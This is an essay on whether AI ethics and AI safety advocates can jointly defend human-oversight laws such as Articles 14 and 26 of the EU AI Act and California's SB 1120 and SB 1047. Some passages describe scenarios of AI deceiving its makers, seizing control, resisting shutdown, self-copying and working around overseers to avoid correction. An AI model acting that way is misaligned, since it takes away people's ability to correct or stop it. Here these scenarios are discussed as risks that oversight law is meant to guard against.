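# Can AI ethics and AI safety advocates defend human-oversight laws together?

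## Who are the two groups, and what does a human-oversight law require?

A human-oversight mandate is a legal duty to have people supervise an artificial intelligence (AI) system, with the power to question, override or stop it. The European Union included such a duty in its AI Act, a general law on AI that entered into force in August 2024. California added a narrower one to its health-insurance law the same year.

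Two groups of advocates support human-oversight laws. Present-harms advocates, often called the AI ethics camp, worry mainly about what AI does to people now: discrimination, wrongful decisions, surveillance, and the loss of due process, meaning a fair procedure when someone in authority makes a decision about you. Loss-of-control advocates, or the AI safety camp, worry mainly that humans will lose the ability to direct or stop advanced AI. Both groups want a human with real authority over the machine, but relations between them have often been poor. The question is whether they can defend the same laws together, and whether doing so strengthens the laws or dilutes each group's concerns.

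### What the groups do

In *On the Troubled Relation Between AI Ethics and AI Safety*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) roughly divides the two fields. AI ethics deals with the incremental and contextual effects of present-day AI, while AI safety puts more weight on the transformative consequences of future AI, including threats to humanity's survival. He adds that both terms are fuzzy and overlap. The division is clearer in the work of particular organisations.

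AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit in Berlin and Zurich, asks people to report cases where an automated system may have discriminated against them over credit, a flat or a job. It has published investigations of the use of face recognition against demonstrators in Georgia and of the Dutch police's decade of predictive policing. It is also openly impatient with the other camp, and argued in a September 2025 position paper that both those who hail AI as humanity's saviour and those who see it as an existential threat miss the real questions of responsibility.

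European Digital Rights (EDRi) describes itself on its *Our work* page as the biggest European network defending rights and freedoms online. It works largely through joint advocacy. When the EU was amending the draft AI Act, EDRi, AlgorithmWatch and eight other organisations, including a disability federation and a criminal-justice group, drafted a statement that 115 civil society organisations signed. Its purpose was to make fundamental rights the centre of the law, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Civil society calls on the EU to put fundamental rights first*.

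In the United States, much of this work falls to civil rights organisations for which AI is one subject among many. One is the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights (2026), a coalition of more than 240 national groups. In July 2026 it wrote to a commission of House Democrats about AI systems that had recommended that landlords exclude qualified Black and Latino renters, and others that had wrongly ended public benefits for people with disabilities. The coalition asked for mandatory bias testing, independent audits and a right for individuals to sue. It also wanted Congress to write disparate impact liability into law, so that people can sue over a discriminatory effect without proving intent. It opposed any pre-emption, meaning federal language that blocks states from making or enforcing their own rules. Its list of safeguards includes "a significant, accessible path to recourse"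 but not a human reviewer. One letter is thin evidence, but it suggests that civil rights groups see human oversight as one tool among several, and not always their first choice.

AI safety organisations do different work. The Future of Life Institute, for example, describes its mission as steering transformative technology away from extreme, large-scale risks. The projects listed on its *Our work* page include a public statement against unsafe superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human), an American advertising campaign for keeping AI under human control, and an index in which seven experts grade the safety practices of nine leading AI companies. The institute also pressed legislators to extend the EU's AI Act to general-purpose systems, which can do many different tasks.

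The Center for AI Safety Action Fund is an American advocacy organisation that frames its work mostly in terms of national security. Its priorities include manufacturing chips domestically, securing computing hardware and preventing malicious use. The Future Society concentrates on international rules. It builds coalitions for "red lines" that no AI developer or user may cross and promotes shared systems for reporting AI incidents across borders.

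The two labels describe concerns fairly well but people badly, because many people and groups fit both labels or neither. The Future Society's list of severe risks includes loss of human control alongside manipulation of human behaviour and dangers to children's safety and rights. The Future of Life Institute campaigns against deepfakes and funds work on inequality and concentrated power, subjects that would fit a present-harms group's existing mission. Trade unions, consumer organisations and disability groups sign letters about AI because it affects their members, and most of them would not describe themselves as part of any AI camp.

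### One decision or the whole system

Human oversight can mean two quite different things in practice, and much of the later argument depends on which of them a law requires.

Decision-level oversight means that a person checks, or can reverse, an individual decision that AI has supported. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1120* (2024) is a clear example. Health insurers use utilization review to decide whether a requested treatment is medically necessary and so whether they will pay for it, and some use software to do this. Under the statute, the software may not deny, delay or modify care based wholly or partly on medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the relevant clinical issues, may determine medical necessity. The clinician must consider the treating provider's recommendation, the patient's history and the patient's individual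 circumstances. If the clinician denies the request, the written notice to the provider must include the name and telephone number of the professional responsible.

The reasoning behind the law is typical of the present-harms side. Its supporters argued, on a California State Senate page about the bill, that an algorithm does not fully know a patient's history and needs and can lead to erroneous or biased decisions. The president of the California Medical Association added that AI has a place in health care but should never replace a trained physician. The law protects individual patients who would otherwise have nobody to argue with about their requests. It is less clear whether software may approve a request by itself. The statute does not list approval among the forbidden acts, but it reserves determinations of medical necessity to clinicians.

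System-level oversight means that people test, monitor, restrict or shut down an AI model or system as a whole. Another California bill from 2024, SB 1047, is a strong example. It covered only models whose training took more than 10^26 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) and cost more than $100 million. According to the campaign page *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, no existing model had reached that size. The bill would have required developers to have cybersecurity precautions, a safety protocol and the ability to shut the model down before they began training it. It aimed to prevent cyberattacks or autonomous crime causing $500 million in damage, and the use of AI to create chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill a day after signing the insurance law.

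SB 1047 would not have required anyone to review a refused claim or a rejected job application. A physician who reviews claims under the insurance law has no power to switch off an AI model, or need for that power. A law can therefore provide one kind of oversight without the other. But some laws include both. The insurance law is mostly about decision-level oversight, but it also gives insurers system-level duties to review the software's performance periodically and keep it open to state inspection.

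The bills' supporters did not divide neatly between the two groups either. In California, an outside organisation can "sponsor" a bill, meaning it promotes the bill and helps steer it through the legislature. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the youth group Encode Justice and the economic-justice organisation Economic Security California sponsored SB 1047 together, according to a California State Senate page on the bill.

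### Articles 14 and 26 of the EU AI Act

The EU's mandate combines both levels. It applies to high-risk systems, a legal category for AI in certain sensitive uses and regulated products. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists examples such as software that sorts CVs, scores exams or decides who can get a loan, and safety components in transport or robot-assisted surgery. The Commission justifies the law by saying that it is often impossible to find out why an AI system reached a decision, which makes it hard to tell whether someone was unfairly disadvantaged when applying for a job or public benefits. A present-harms advocate would recognise this concern.

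Article 14 requires makers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them for as long as they are in use (European Commission, *Article 14*, wording in force). The aim is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, both when customers use the system as intended and when they misuse it in ways the maker could reasonably foresee. Oversight must match the risks, the context and the system's level of autonomy.

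Responsibility starts with the provider, the company that puts the system on the market. It must build oversight measures into the product where that is technically feasible, or specify measures for the deployer (the organisation that uses the system) to carry out, or do both. The product must then enable the overseer, "as appropriate and proportionate", to do five things:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it well enough to detect anomalies and malfunctions;
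- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency of people to accept a machine's output when they should question it;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system in a given situation, or disregard, override or reverse what it produces;
- intervene in its operation, or halt it in a safe state with a stop button or a similar procedure.

For remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd, the deployer also may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. This rule does not apply to police, migration, border or asylum uses where the rule is disproportionate under EU or national law. That is a large exception for groups such as AlgorithmWatch, since the police are among the users they worry about most.

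Human oversight under Article 14 would achieve little if the overseers were untrained. Article 26 therefore requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need, according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page. Authority is especially important, and an overseer who needs a superior's permission to contradict the system has little of it. Deployers must also monitor how the system operates. If they have reason to think that it presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must suspend its use and inform the provider and the market surveillance authority. They must generally also tell people when they use a listed high-risk system to make or assist decisions about them.

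The override power is decision-level oversight, and the stop button and the duty to suspend are system-level oversight. Because the two articles cover both kinds, they are obvious candidates for a joint defence, although their wording gives each group less than it might seem to.

Article 14 requires the provider to make intervention possible but, apart from the biometric rule, does not require anyone to review each decision before it takes effect. A bank that assigned one well-trained officer to watch a system scoring thousands of loan applications a day might well comply with Articles 14 and 26 as worded, particularly because Article 26 lets deployers organise their own resources. California's insurance law is much stricter on this point, because it makes a refusal unlawful without a clinician's own determination.

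Loss-of-control advocates face a different limit, because the stop button halts a system for only one deployer. A hospital that switches off its triage software does not switch off the underlying model, which may keep running for every other customer. The Act deals with general-purpose AI models in a separate chapter, and Article 14 becomes relevant only when someone builds a high-risk system on one.

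Neither article binds anyone yet. After amendments in 2026, the high-risk rules will apply from December 2027 to the listed uses and from August 2028 to AI in regulated products, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

### Sudden and gradual loss of control

A stop button makes most sense against a sudden loss of control. In the scenario that long dominated AI safety, a highly capable system with its own goals, perhaps after deceiving its makers for a time, suddenly tries to seize a decisive advantage over humanity. One system is responsible, and someone has a moment, however short, to intervene.

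*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes another route to the same end, in which humans lose influence over society through many separate handovers of work and decisions to AI, with no single takeover. The paper argues that economies, states and cultures serve human interests tolerably well because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, and, less visibly, because these systems need people to function. Firms need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers who might refuse an order. In the US, labour's share of national income has stayed near 60 percent for over a century. If AI replaces people in these roles, the systems will no longer depend on them, and much of the pressure to keep people content will disappear. The paper compares the result to states that live off oil revenue and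 can give less attention to their citizens. The effects also spread, because economic power brings political influence, which in turn shapes the economy. At the end of the process, humans can no longer command resources or affect outcomes, possibly not even enough to secure their own survival.

This can happen even if every AI system does exactly what its owner asked and every handover looks sensible to the people who make it. So there may never be a moment when an overseer would think of pressing the stop button.

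This argument about incentives depends on assumptions about the future. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume, openly or tacitly, that AI will keep progressing without interruption. If progress stalled, or if people stayed indispensable in enough roles, the process would stop at an early stage. The scenario still matters for oversight laws because it gives loss-of-control advocates a reason to care about ordinary decisions in insurance companies and benefit offices, where some of the handovers would occur.

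Kulveit and colleagues include mandatory human oversight of critical decisions among their proposed remedies, but they do not expect it to last. Firms that keep strict oversight would probably fall behind competitors that let AI decide, and the more a rule costs, the stronger the temptation to evade it. A country that kept its rules while others dropped theirs would face the same problem. Kulveit and colleagues therefore expect such limits to serve mostly as stopgaps while people look for something more durable.

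## How deep is the split, and what has been proposed to bridge it?

AI ethics and AI safety advocates quarrelled in public for most of 2023, even though both may have reason to care about decisions in benefit offices. Researchers have since tried to measure how far apart the two groups are, and several have proposed ways for them to work together.

### The disputes of 2023

The dispute began with the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter of 22 March that more than 31,000 people eventually signed. They called on all AI laboratories to pause for at least six months the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. The signatories asked whether people should develop nonhuman minds that might one day outnumber and replace them. They also asked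 about propaganda and the loss of fulfilling jobs, and most of their policy requests were fairly conventional: specialised regulators, independent audits, watermarks for synthetic media and liability for harm.

"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the risks of large language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, came first in the letter's alphabetical reference list. In a reply quoted in Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*, the four agreed with several of the letter's recommendations, including watermarking, which they had proposed themselves, but thought that "fearmongering and AI hype" about imagined digital minds overshadowed the useful parts. According to DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, a summary from Gebru's research institute, the harms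 of AI are already here and follow from what people and corporations do with automated systems. In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Mitchell said, "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have."

The two sides already agreed on some concrete measures, but they disagreed about the pause and, more bitterly, about which danger should be at the centre of the debate. The institute's funding made the dispute worse. Its largest listed donor in 2021 was Elon Musk's foundation, which gave about €3.5 million, according to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*, and Mitchell complained that the letter's priorities suited the institute's supporters.

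On 30 May the Center for AI Safety released a one-sentence statement calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 researchers, executives and other professionals signed it, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic (Goudarzi, 2023). Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, tried to preempt the criticism that the statement distracted from other risks. In a post quoted by Time, he listed systemic bias and misinformation among the other important risks and argued that societies can manage several at once, "not 'either/or' but 'yes/and'". The statement itself mentioned none of those other risks. Bender replied that people should worry about the real harms that corporations do in the name of AI, not about Skynet, the murderous computer in the *Terminator* films, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open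 letter on A.I.'s dangers* (2023).

In November 2023, the British government held an AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, mainly about "frontier" models, the most capable ones. Some of the few civil society participants responded with a joint statement, the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Post-Summit civil society communique* (2023). They asked governments to prioritize regulating well-established harms from algorithms that set workers' pay, automated decisions about benefits, and biometric systems in migration and schools. They warned that treating a narrow part of the industry as the main experts on AI would further concentrate power in it.

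The tone was firm, but the content was more conciliatory than in the earlier exchanges. The signatories did not dismiss future risks, but argued that institutions and laws built for today's problems lay the groundwork for dealing with tomorrow's. They also asked for independent testing at every stage of development and deployment, which a loss-of-control advocate would want too. Some organisations worked across the divide even in the quarrel's worst year. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank concerned with extreme risks, signed alongside the AI Now Institute and the Algorithmic Justice League. A week earlier, the Future of Life Institute and Encode Justice had published a joint letter asking for three American policies against both current and future harms.

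### The two complaints

Present-harms advocates can argue that money, talent and public attention are limited, which is a better argument than simply claiming that extinction is science fiction. Wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, and discrimination in housing and health care are happening now, as an article in Scientific American said in response to the extinction statement. If resources go first to a speculative catastrophe, people who are already being harmed must wait until somebody has dealt with it, and nobody can say when that will be.

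*Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) also describes a commercial complaint about talk of extinction. Such talk makes a company's product sound powerful, which attracts investors and recruits. It also lets executives call for regulation of some future machine while they avoid questions about copyright, surveillance and badly paid workers. This complaint could be correct even if everyone involved were sincere and the extinction risk were real. For oversight laws, the worry is that legislators will require an off switch for models that nobody has built yet and then consider AI dealt with. California's SB 1047, which set a threshold that no existing model had reached, is easy to read as an example.

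Loss-of-control advocates argue from the scale of the possible harm. In a 2024 draft of his chapter, Häggström argues that people could, in the not-too-distant future, build machines vastly better than humans at whatever it takes to gain power. Unless developers succeed in giving such a machine goals that match human values, he argues, it may acquire different ones and put them ahead of human welfare, and nobody has a convincing plan for preventing this. If he is right, the victims would include everyone whom present-harms advocates are trying to protect, and no court or regulator would be left to put things right. Bristow and colleagues convey this complaint by comparing work on bias alone to rearranging the deck chairs on the *Titanic*. Loss-of-control advocates also resent being answered with words like "alarmism" when they have asked for a counterargument.

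Häggström found that calls for the other side to be quiet came overwhelmingly from the ethics side, though he had expected them from both. On the safety side, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton called replacement by smarter machines a more serious threat than bias and discrimination, but added in the same sentence that people need to confront bias urgently. Häggström acknowledges that he belongs mostly to the safety side, however, and he relies on his own reading and conversations. Bristow and colleagues report that some people on the safety side have belittled present harms as "pet issues" and gloated over their own press coverage. They withhold some references to protect individuals, so it is hard to tell how common this is.

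Much of the split comes from a disagreement about probability. According to Bristow and colleagues, loss-of-control advocates think developers will eventually be able to build autonomous systems that nobody can control, while present-harms advocates consider the chance of this negligible, if not zero, for the foreseeable future. The two sides also differ in their values. Loss-of-control advocates tend to weigh the interests of the greatest number of people, including future generations, while present-harms advocates give priority to those who already bear the heaviest burdens. A more civil debate would not settle either disagreement. Researchers have begun to test a separate, empirical question, which is whether attention to one concern actually reduces attention to the other.

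### How separate are the researchers?

*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) is the largest attempt to measure the divide. Roytburg and Miller began with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences on machine learning, language processing, and AI ethics and safety, held between 2020 and 2025. They searched for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, then had a language model check whether each matching paper was relevant. This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. A paper whose keywords all came from one list counted as pure safety or pure ethics, and any other paper counted as mixed. Only 609 papers, or 9.5 percent, were mixed.

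They then drew a network linking authors who had written a paper together, leaving out anyone with only one paper. In this network, 83.1 percent of collaborations stayed within one field. The paper's conclusion that the divide is "structural" rests on this figure.

The 83.1 percent figure seems to describe only links between researchers who have stayed in one field. Of the 4,564 authors in the network, 51 percent had keywords from both lists in their work and so counted as mixed. The published percentages for safety, for ethics and for the whole network fit together exactly if the calculation leaves these people out. The separation among single-field researchers is still large, since roughly half of their links would have stayed inside their field if they had chosen partners without regard to it.

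Roytburg and Miller also measured how much the connection between the fields depends on a few people. For each pair of a safety author and an ethics author, they traced the shortest chain of co-authors between them. The best-connected 1 percent of authors lay on 58.0 percent of these chains, and the best-connected 5 percent lay on 88.1 percent. (The abstract gives the second figure for 5 percent of *papers*, but the results count authors.) Very little of this concentration has to do with the split, because the figures were still 52.9 and 86.4 percent when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random. Authors with many co-authors lie on most of the paths in almost any network of this kind, so the figures don't show that the link between the fields is unusually fragile.

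In a more informative test, they found that 16.9 percent of safety-ethics pairs could reach each other within five steps, compared with 21.5 percent under random labels, which is a moderate gap. When they removed the 400 best-connected authors, the share of collaborations inside one field rose from 83.1 to 90.7 percent, which supports the claim that prominent people do much of the bridging.

It is unclear how much this matters for legislation. The safety literature includes a lot of engineering work on robustness (how well a system copes with unfamiliar data) by researchers who may have no opinion about losing control of AI. People can also testify for the same bill without having written a paper together. The study is therefore weak evidence that organisations in the two fields could not work together, though it is good evidence that many of the researchers do not.

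### Four ways of handling the disagreement

Co-authorship data cannot show whether people who work apart are hostile or merely busy. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, distinguish four modes of engagement:

- *Radical confrontation* means trying to discredit the other side. Confrontation can expose hidden assumptions and power relations, but in its radical form it tends to turn into personal attacks and drive newcomers away.
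- *Disengagement* means refusing to discuss the disagreement, often in the name of neutrality or of getting on with technical work. Stereotypes survive because nobody examines them.
- *Compartmentalised coexistence* means sharing conferences and coalitions while following separate agendas. One group handles fairness and the other handles alignment (making AI pursue the goals its developers intend), and problems that fall between the two get lost.
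- *Critical bridging* means stating the disagreements openly, including those that nobody can resolve, and building selective cooperation around shared problems.

These categories apply quite well to legislation. Groups in confrontation would lobby against each other's bills, and disengaged groups would ignore them. Under compartmentalised coexistence, both might sign a letter with ten demands, five from each side, and then lobby only for their own five. Critical bridging would require them to work out together what a single clause should do. A legislator would learn little from the letter about what either group would fight for, though it may look the most impressive of these outcomes.

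Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh prefer critical bridging and looked for shared problems to support it. They collected 1,770 ethics papers, which make up the complete proceedings of that field's two main conferences since 2018. Safety has no comparable conference of its own, so they assembled 1,780 safety papers by extending an earlier collection with work from 35 laboratories and various individuals. After an automated analysis of the vocabulary, one of them read each title and abstract and assigned up to three risks and three remedies from a detailed list. The same person did this twice, first with the list for the paper's own field and then with both fields' lists combined. The second round shows where ethics papers deal with safety problems and where safety papers deal with ethics problems.

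Some subjects belonged almost entirely to one field. Ethics researchers studied algorithmic management of workers, data collection without consent, and people's lack of recourse against automated decisions. Safety researchers studied AI systems that improve themselves, collusion between systems, and ways to monitor a model's written reasoning. Ethics researchers also often involved affected people in their research, which safety researchers almost never did.

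Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also found seven concerns that both fields share: systems that nobody can explain, unreliable tests of AI, developers who disclose too little about their data, inadequate governance, poorly specified systems, systems that fail when conditions change, and malicious use. But the two fields often have different reasons for these concerns. Ethics researchers mostly want explanations so that someone is accountable when a system fails, while safety researchers want them to prevent the failure. A legal duty to explain a system could serve both purposes, though perhaps not with the same explanation. A diagram of the model's internal circuits would not help an applicant who has lost a benefit and needs to know which fact counted against her.

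The language of the two fields has also grown more similar over the years, mainly because safety papers have moved closer to the typical ethics paper. The fields may really be converging, but Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh concede that the similarity might also be an effect of AI writing tools, which make all academic prose sound alike.

A more basic limit of their method is that they sorted the papers into two fields at the start, based on where the papers came from, so they could not discover whether two was the right number. One person coded the papers, from abstracts alone. The researchers also deliberately set aside aims that might be irreconcilable, though they acknowledged that confrontation can be useful where a compromise would dilute a rule. An advocate deciding whether to trade away a clause needs to know about those aims. The overlaps are still useful as a list of possible material for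 a law.

### Dropping "near-term" and "long-term"

An older proposal is to change the vocabulary. People used to describe the divide as one between near-term and long-term issues. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020) argue in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* that this mixes up four questions: how advanced the AI systems are, how far in the future their effects lie, how certain those effects are, and how extreme they are. Each is a matter of degree, and the answer to one doesn't settle the others. Today's systems, for example, could have very long-lasting effects by entrenching an inequality that later generations cannot undo or by changing what people expect of privacy. If every issue must be either "near" or "long", it is unclear which side should work on such cases.

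The confusion has led to misunderstandings. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni once argued against the philosopher Nick Bostrom's warnings about superintelligence by citing a survey in which experts did not expect it soon, but Bostrom's argument did not depend on its coming soon. According to Prunkl and Whittlestone, the two actually disagreed about whether working on the problem today was important and likely to help.

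Newer forecasts have strengthened Prunkl and Whittlestone's case against the labels. Häggström points out that many forecasts of transformative AI had shrunk from decades to single-digit years by 2024, which makes "long-term" an odd name for the risk. But better labels would leave much of the disagreement unresolved. Prunkl and Whittlestone suggest that a tension between working on harms that are certain and harms that are extreme may be a central driver of the divide. A person can accept all four of their distinctions and still think it wrong to spend public money on an unproven danger.

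Their analysis suggests that cooperation on a law should be easiest where it covers systems already in use whose effects could be severe or hard to reverse. A duty to oversee AI that decides on welfare benefits nationwide might qualify. Cooperation should be hardest on a bill at one end of the scale, and SB 1047 and California's insurance law were at opposite ends. The analysis gives no reason to expect that supporters of one would campaign hard for the other, though it doesn't rule that out.

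### Agreeing on the rule but not the reason

Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, propose that the two groups make an incompletely theorised agreement, which means agreeing on a rule or action while disagreeing about the reasons for it. The American constitutional scholar Cass Sunstein developed the idea in the 1990s to explain how judges with incompatible theories of justice can still reach the same result in a case. A well-known example outside the courts is the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, whose drafters held very different views about where rights come from.

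Stix and Maas give two conditions. The theoretical disagreement must be relatively intractable, either because no answer is in sight or because people lack the time to argue it through. Both sides must also want to solve the same urgent practical problem. They suggest several candidates, including rules for military AI, measures against AI-generated disinformation, and limits on technologies that let authorities shape what people see and believe. One group might oppose such technologies because they exploit people today, and the other because a future regime could use them to lock in its values indefinitely.

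Human oversight seems to meet both conditions. People will not agree soon on how likely we are to lose control of AI, and legislators are writing the rules now.

Stix and Maas say openly that their proposal assumes a community has much more influence on policy when it presents a united front. Their evidence is three historical cases. A public feud in 2003 between the nanotechnology pioneers Eric Drexler and Richard Smalley reduced their field to a caricature and may have weakened its political influence. Biologists who met at Asilomar in 1975 agreed on standards for genetic engineering, and a community of scientists who opposed missile defences helped prepare the ground for the 1972 treaty limiting them. These cases show that unity can help, but they are weaker support for unity *without* shared reasons, because the arms-control scientists succeeded partly by spreading a common theory of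 how nuclear deterrence works. The Universal Declaration is the better precedent, but it is a document of principles, which is the kind of text that Stix and Maas warn against.

That warning describes one of three weaknesses that Stix and Maas admit. A careless agreement may settle on a vague principle, such as "responsible AI development", that requires nothing specific of anyone. "Meaningful human oversight" could easily become another such phrase. Both groups could endorse it while one meant a doctor reading a patient's file and the other meant an engineer who can shut a system down.

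Such agreements can also break down easily, because the parties have never discussed where their agreement ends. Suppose a government offered to keep either the override power or the stop button in Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, but not both. Present-harms advocates would have reason to choose the override, while loss-of-control advocates would have reason to choose the stop button. An agreement that left out their reasons would not help them decide.

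Finally, agreeing early on one policy may cut short a discussion that would have led both groups to prefer a different one. Stix and Maas accept that their proposal is a stopgap.

If they are right, the two groups should be able to support a clause that requires a specific act, such as an independent test or a review by a named person, without first resolving their disagreements. We should expect less from joint statements of principle. The alliance should come under the most strain during amendments, when legislators ask which parts their supporters could do without.

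### The same companies

Some supporters of an alliance take a more political view. They argue that present harms and existential risks both come from a small number of AI companies making decisions that affect everyone without any real outside control. Whether a language model is a mindless parrot or nearly a superintelligence, in their view, the same firms are racing to release it, and the remedy is to slow them down, counter the hype and subject them to public scrutiny.

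Bristow and colleagues find that the two sides share a distrust of technology companies and a belief in robust regulation. The Bletchley signatories insisted that companies must not evaluate their own work, and the people behind the pause letter did not want to leave decisions about AI to unelected technology leaders. Häggström quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote in December 2022, when users were getting the newly released ChatGPT to produce racist slurs and drug recipes. Alexander argued that the leading companies did not know how to control their AI, and that until they did, neither the people worried about racism nor the people worried about extinction would get what they wanted.

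But the argument fits some harms much better than others. When a landlord rejects a tenant on the advice of screening software, or an agency wrongly cuts off someone's benefits, the landlord or agency is at least partly responsible, and the software may have nothing to do with the leading AI companies. Slowing those companies down would not restore the benefits. The handovers in gradual disempowerment are also spread across thousands of employers and public offices, most of which are only customers of the AI industry.

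The two groups also have different relationships with the AI companies. The heads of three leading laboratories signed the extinction statement, which gave many present-harms advocates a reason to distrust it. The groups also mean different things by "hype". Present-harms advocates want everyone to stop exaggerating what AI can do, while loss-of-control advocates think most people still underestimate it.

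On these terms, AI ethics and AI safety advocates are therefore most likely to cooperate on laws aimed at developers, such as requirements for independent audits, legal liability, and duties to disclose tests and incidents. System-level oversight fits within such laws. Decision-level oversight mostly binds the organisations that use AI, such as insurers, employers and public agencies, so anger at a few large developers gives loss-of-control advocates little reason to work on it.

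### A common opponent

Häggström thinks the conflict rests mostly on misunderstandings and that, if there must be a fight, the two groups should join forces against AI accelerationists, who think the greatest danger is caution because excessive regulation could delay or prevent the benefits of AI. In the 2024 draft he names the investor Marc Andreessen, the economist Tyler Cowen and the computer scientist Yann LeCun. Both groups want society to take risks seriously and proceed carefully, and accelerationists play down the concerns of both.

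Häggström acknowledges that three camps allow three alliances of two against one, and that people have proposed all of them. In a public debate in June 2023, LeCun and the AI researcher Melanie Mitchell, whom Häggström counts as an ethicist, argued together against Yoshua Bengio and Max Tegmark that AI poses no existential risk. The philosopher Émile Torres puts safety advocates and accelerationists on the same side, arguing that both grew out of the same futurist movements and ultimately want superintelligence. In Torres's view, safety advocates would join the race once they believed the control problem was solved.

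Häggström used to find this absurd but now grants that it has some basis, because the heads of the leading laboratories sign warnings about extinction and race ahead anyway. He still objects to how Torres and Gebru argue. He notes that when they quoted Hinton's comparison of the two threats, they cut the last 14 words, in which Hinton called for urgent action on bias.

Torres's suspicion may apply to an executive who expects to profit from a superintelligence that stays under control, but it applies much less to someone campaigning to prohibit superintelligence. A group focused on present harms would probably do better to judge a potential ally by its record on particular bills than by the origins of its ideas.

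A common opponent helps the two groups mainly when they are resisting changes to the law. If a government proposes to repeal an oversight duty, or to stop states from passing their own, both groups can oppose it without agreeing on a replacement. Writing a new law is harder, because they must agree on whom it binds and what the overseer is for. Häggström predicts broad alliances against deregulation but says little about who would draft the next bill.

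Bristow and colleagues offer more modest and perhaps more practical advice. They recommend institutions with separate teams for separate concerns, empirical tests of disputed claims, and what they call "surprising validators", people who speak up when they agree with the other side or disagree with their own. Examples would be a civil rights lawyer who testified for a frontier bill or an AI safety researcher who testified for a patient's right to a human decision. They add that some present-harms advocates first want loss-of-control advocates to concede that talk of extinction benefits AI companies, whether or not the risk is real. Loss-of-control advocates could grant this without giving up any of their own argument. Häggström suggests that his own side make another concession and stop appealing to the trillions of people who might live in the far future, since it would be enough to say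 that people alive today could die.

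## Do the two groups want a human overseer for the same reasons?

An incompletely theorised agreement lets the two groups support a clause without comparing their reasons for it. The reasons still matter to whoever implements the clause, because they determine what an overseer should look at and what counts as a failure of oversight.

### Why present-harms advocates want an overseer

The most familiar reason for wanting a human overseer is to correct errors. Someone claiming a benefit may have missed an appointment because she was in hospital. A caseworker can phone her and find that out, while software that has only the attendance record will probably count the absence against her.

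Present-harms advocates also want to prevent discrimination, but a person who checks single decisions is much less useful for that. A caseworker reviewing one refusal cannot see that the system refuses one group twice as often as another, and each refusal may look reasonable by itself. Somebody has to compare thousands of decisions to find the pattern. This may be why the Leadership Conference's letter asked for audits but not for a human reviewer.

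People also want an explanation of the decision and someone who will answer for it. Roytburg and Miller describe ethics research on both. Accountability researchers ask which person or institution the law should hold responsible when an automated system does harm, and transparency researchers try to make automated decisions understandable to the people they affect. California's insurance law serves both aims to a small extent by making insurers name the professional who refused a request.

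The last reason is dignity. Someone who loses her income because of a score may object that nobody considered her case, and her objection stands even if the score was right. Evidence about error rates weakens this reason the least, but it is also the hardest reason to write into a law, since an official who glances at a screen and clicks "confirm" has technically considered the case. Engineers have a related complaint about AI ethics in general, that demands for justice or inclusivity may be too vague for anyone to build into a model. Roytburg and Miller call this the "scoping argument". An oversight duty partly avoids this problem because it gives the task to a person instead of a model.

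According to Roytburg and Miller, ethics researchers often do not treat a discriminatory result as a malfunction. The system may be doing what its buyer wanted, using data that reflect decades of unequal treatment, so these researchers ask whose interests its objective serves. An overseer who may only correct outputs has no power to raise that question.

### Why loss-of-control advocates want one

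The Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) is a useful primary text for the other side. The first group of its 33 principles, "Keeping Humans in Charge", is mostly about correcting or stopping a system that does not do what people intend. Under these principles, powerful systems must have an off-switch that works promptly, and developers must not build systems that can copy themselves, improve themselves autonomously or resist shutdown. If it is not obvious that people can control a highly autonomous system, independent reviewers with the authority to prohibit it must examine it before anyone develops it.

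Loss-of-control advocates want people to establish control early, while AI systems are still too weak to get around it. A misaligned system, if it is capable enough, may work around an overseer who tries to correct it, because correction would stop it from achieving its own goals. People also need a way to supervise systems that produce far more work than anyone can check, or work too difficult for the checker to judge. Safety researchers call this problem scalable oversight.

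Loss-of-control advocates also want to preserve human skill. The Future of Life Institute asks that people have both the "authority and capacity" to understand, guide and override AI. Another of the declaration's principles is that AI should not "enfeeble" its users. Unlike authority, capacity can disappear without anyone deciding to give it up. An official who has not decided a claim in ten years may still have the legal power to overrule the software but not know when to use it. An institution can lose its capacity too, when the last people who know how to do the work retire.

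Gradual disempowerment provides a slightly different reason, which concerns the overseer's place in society more than what the overseer does to the machine. If institutions serve people partly because they need them, as Kulveit and colleagues argue, then it helps to have a caseworker whose agreement the agency really needs. The declaration addresses the same worry more broadly by requiring democratic support for decisions about AI's role in work and civic life and opposing uses of AI that irreversibly limit humanity's options.

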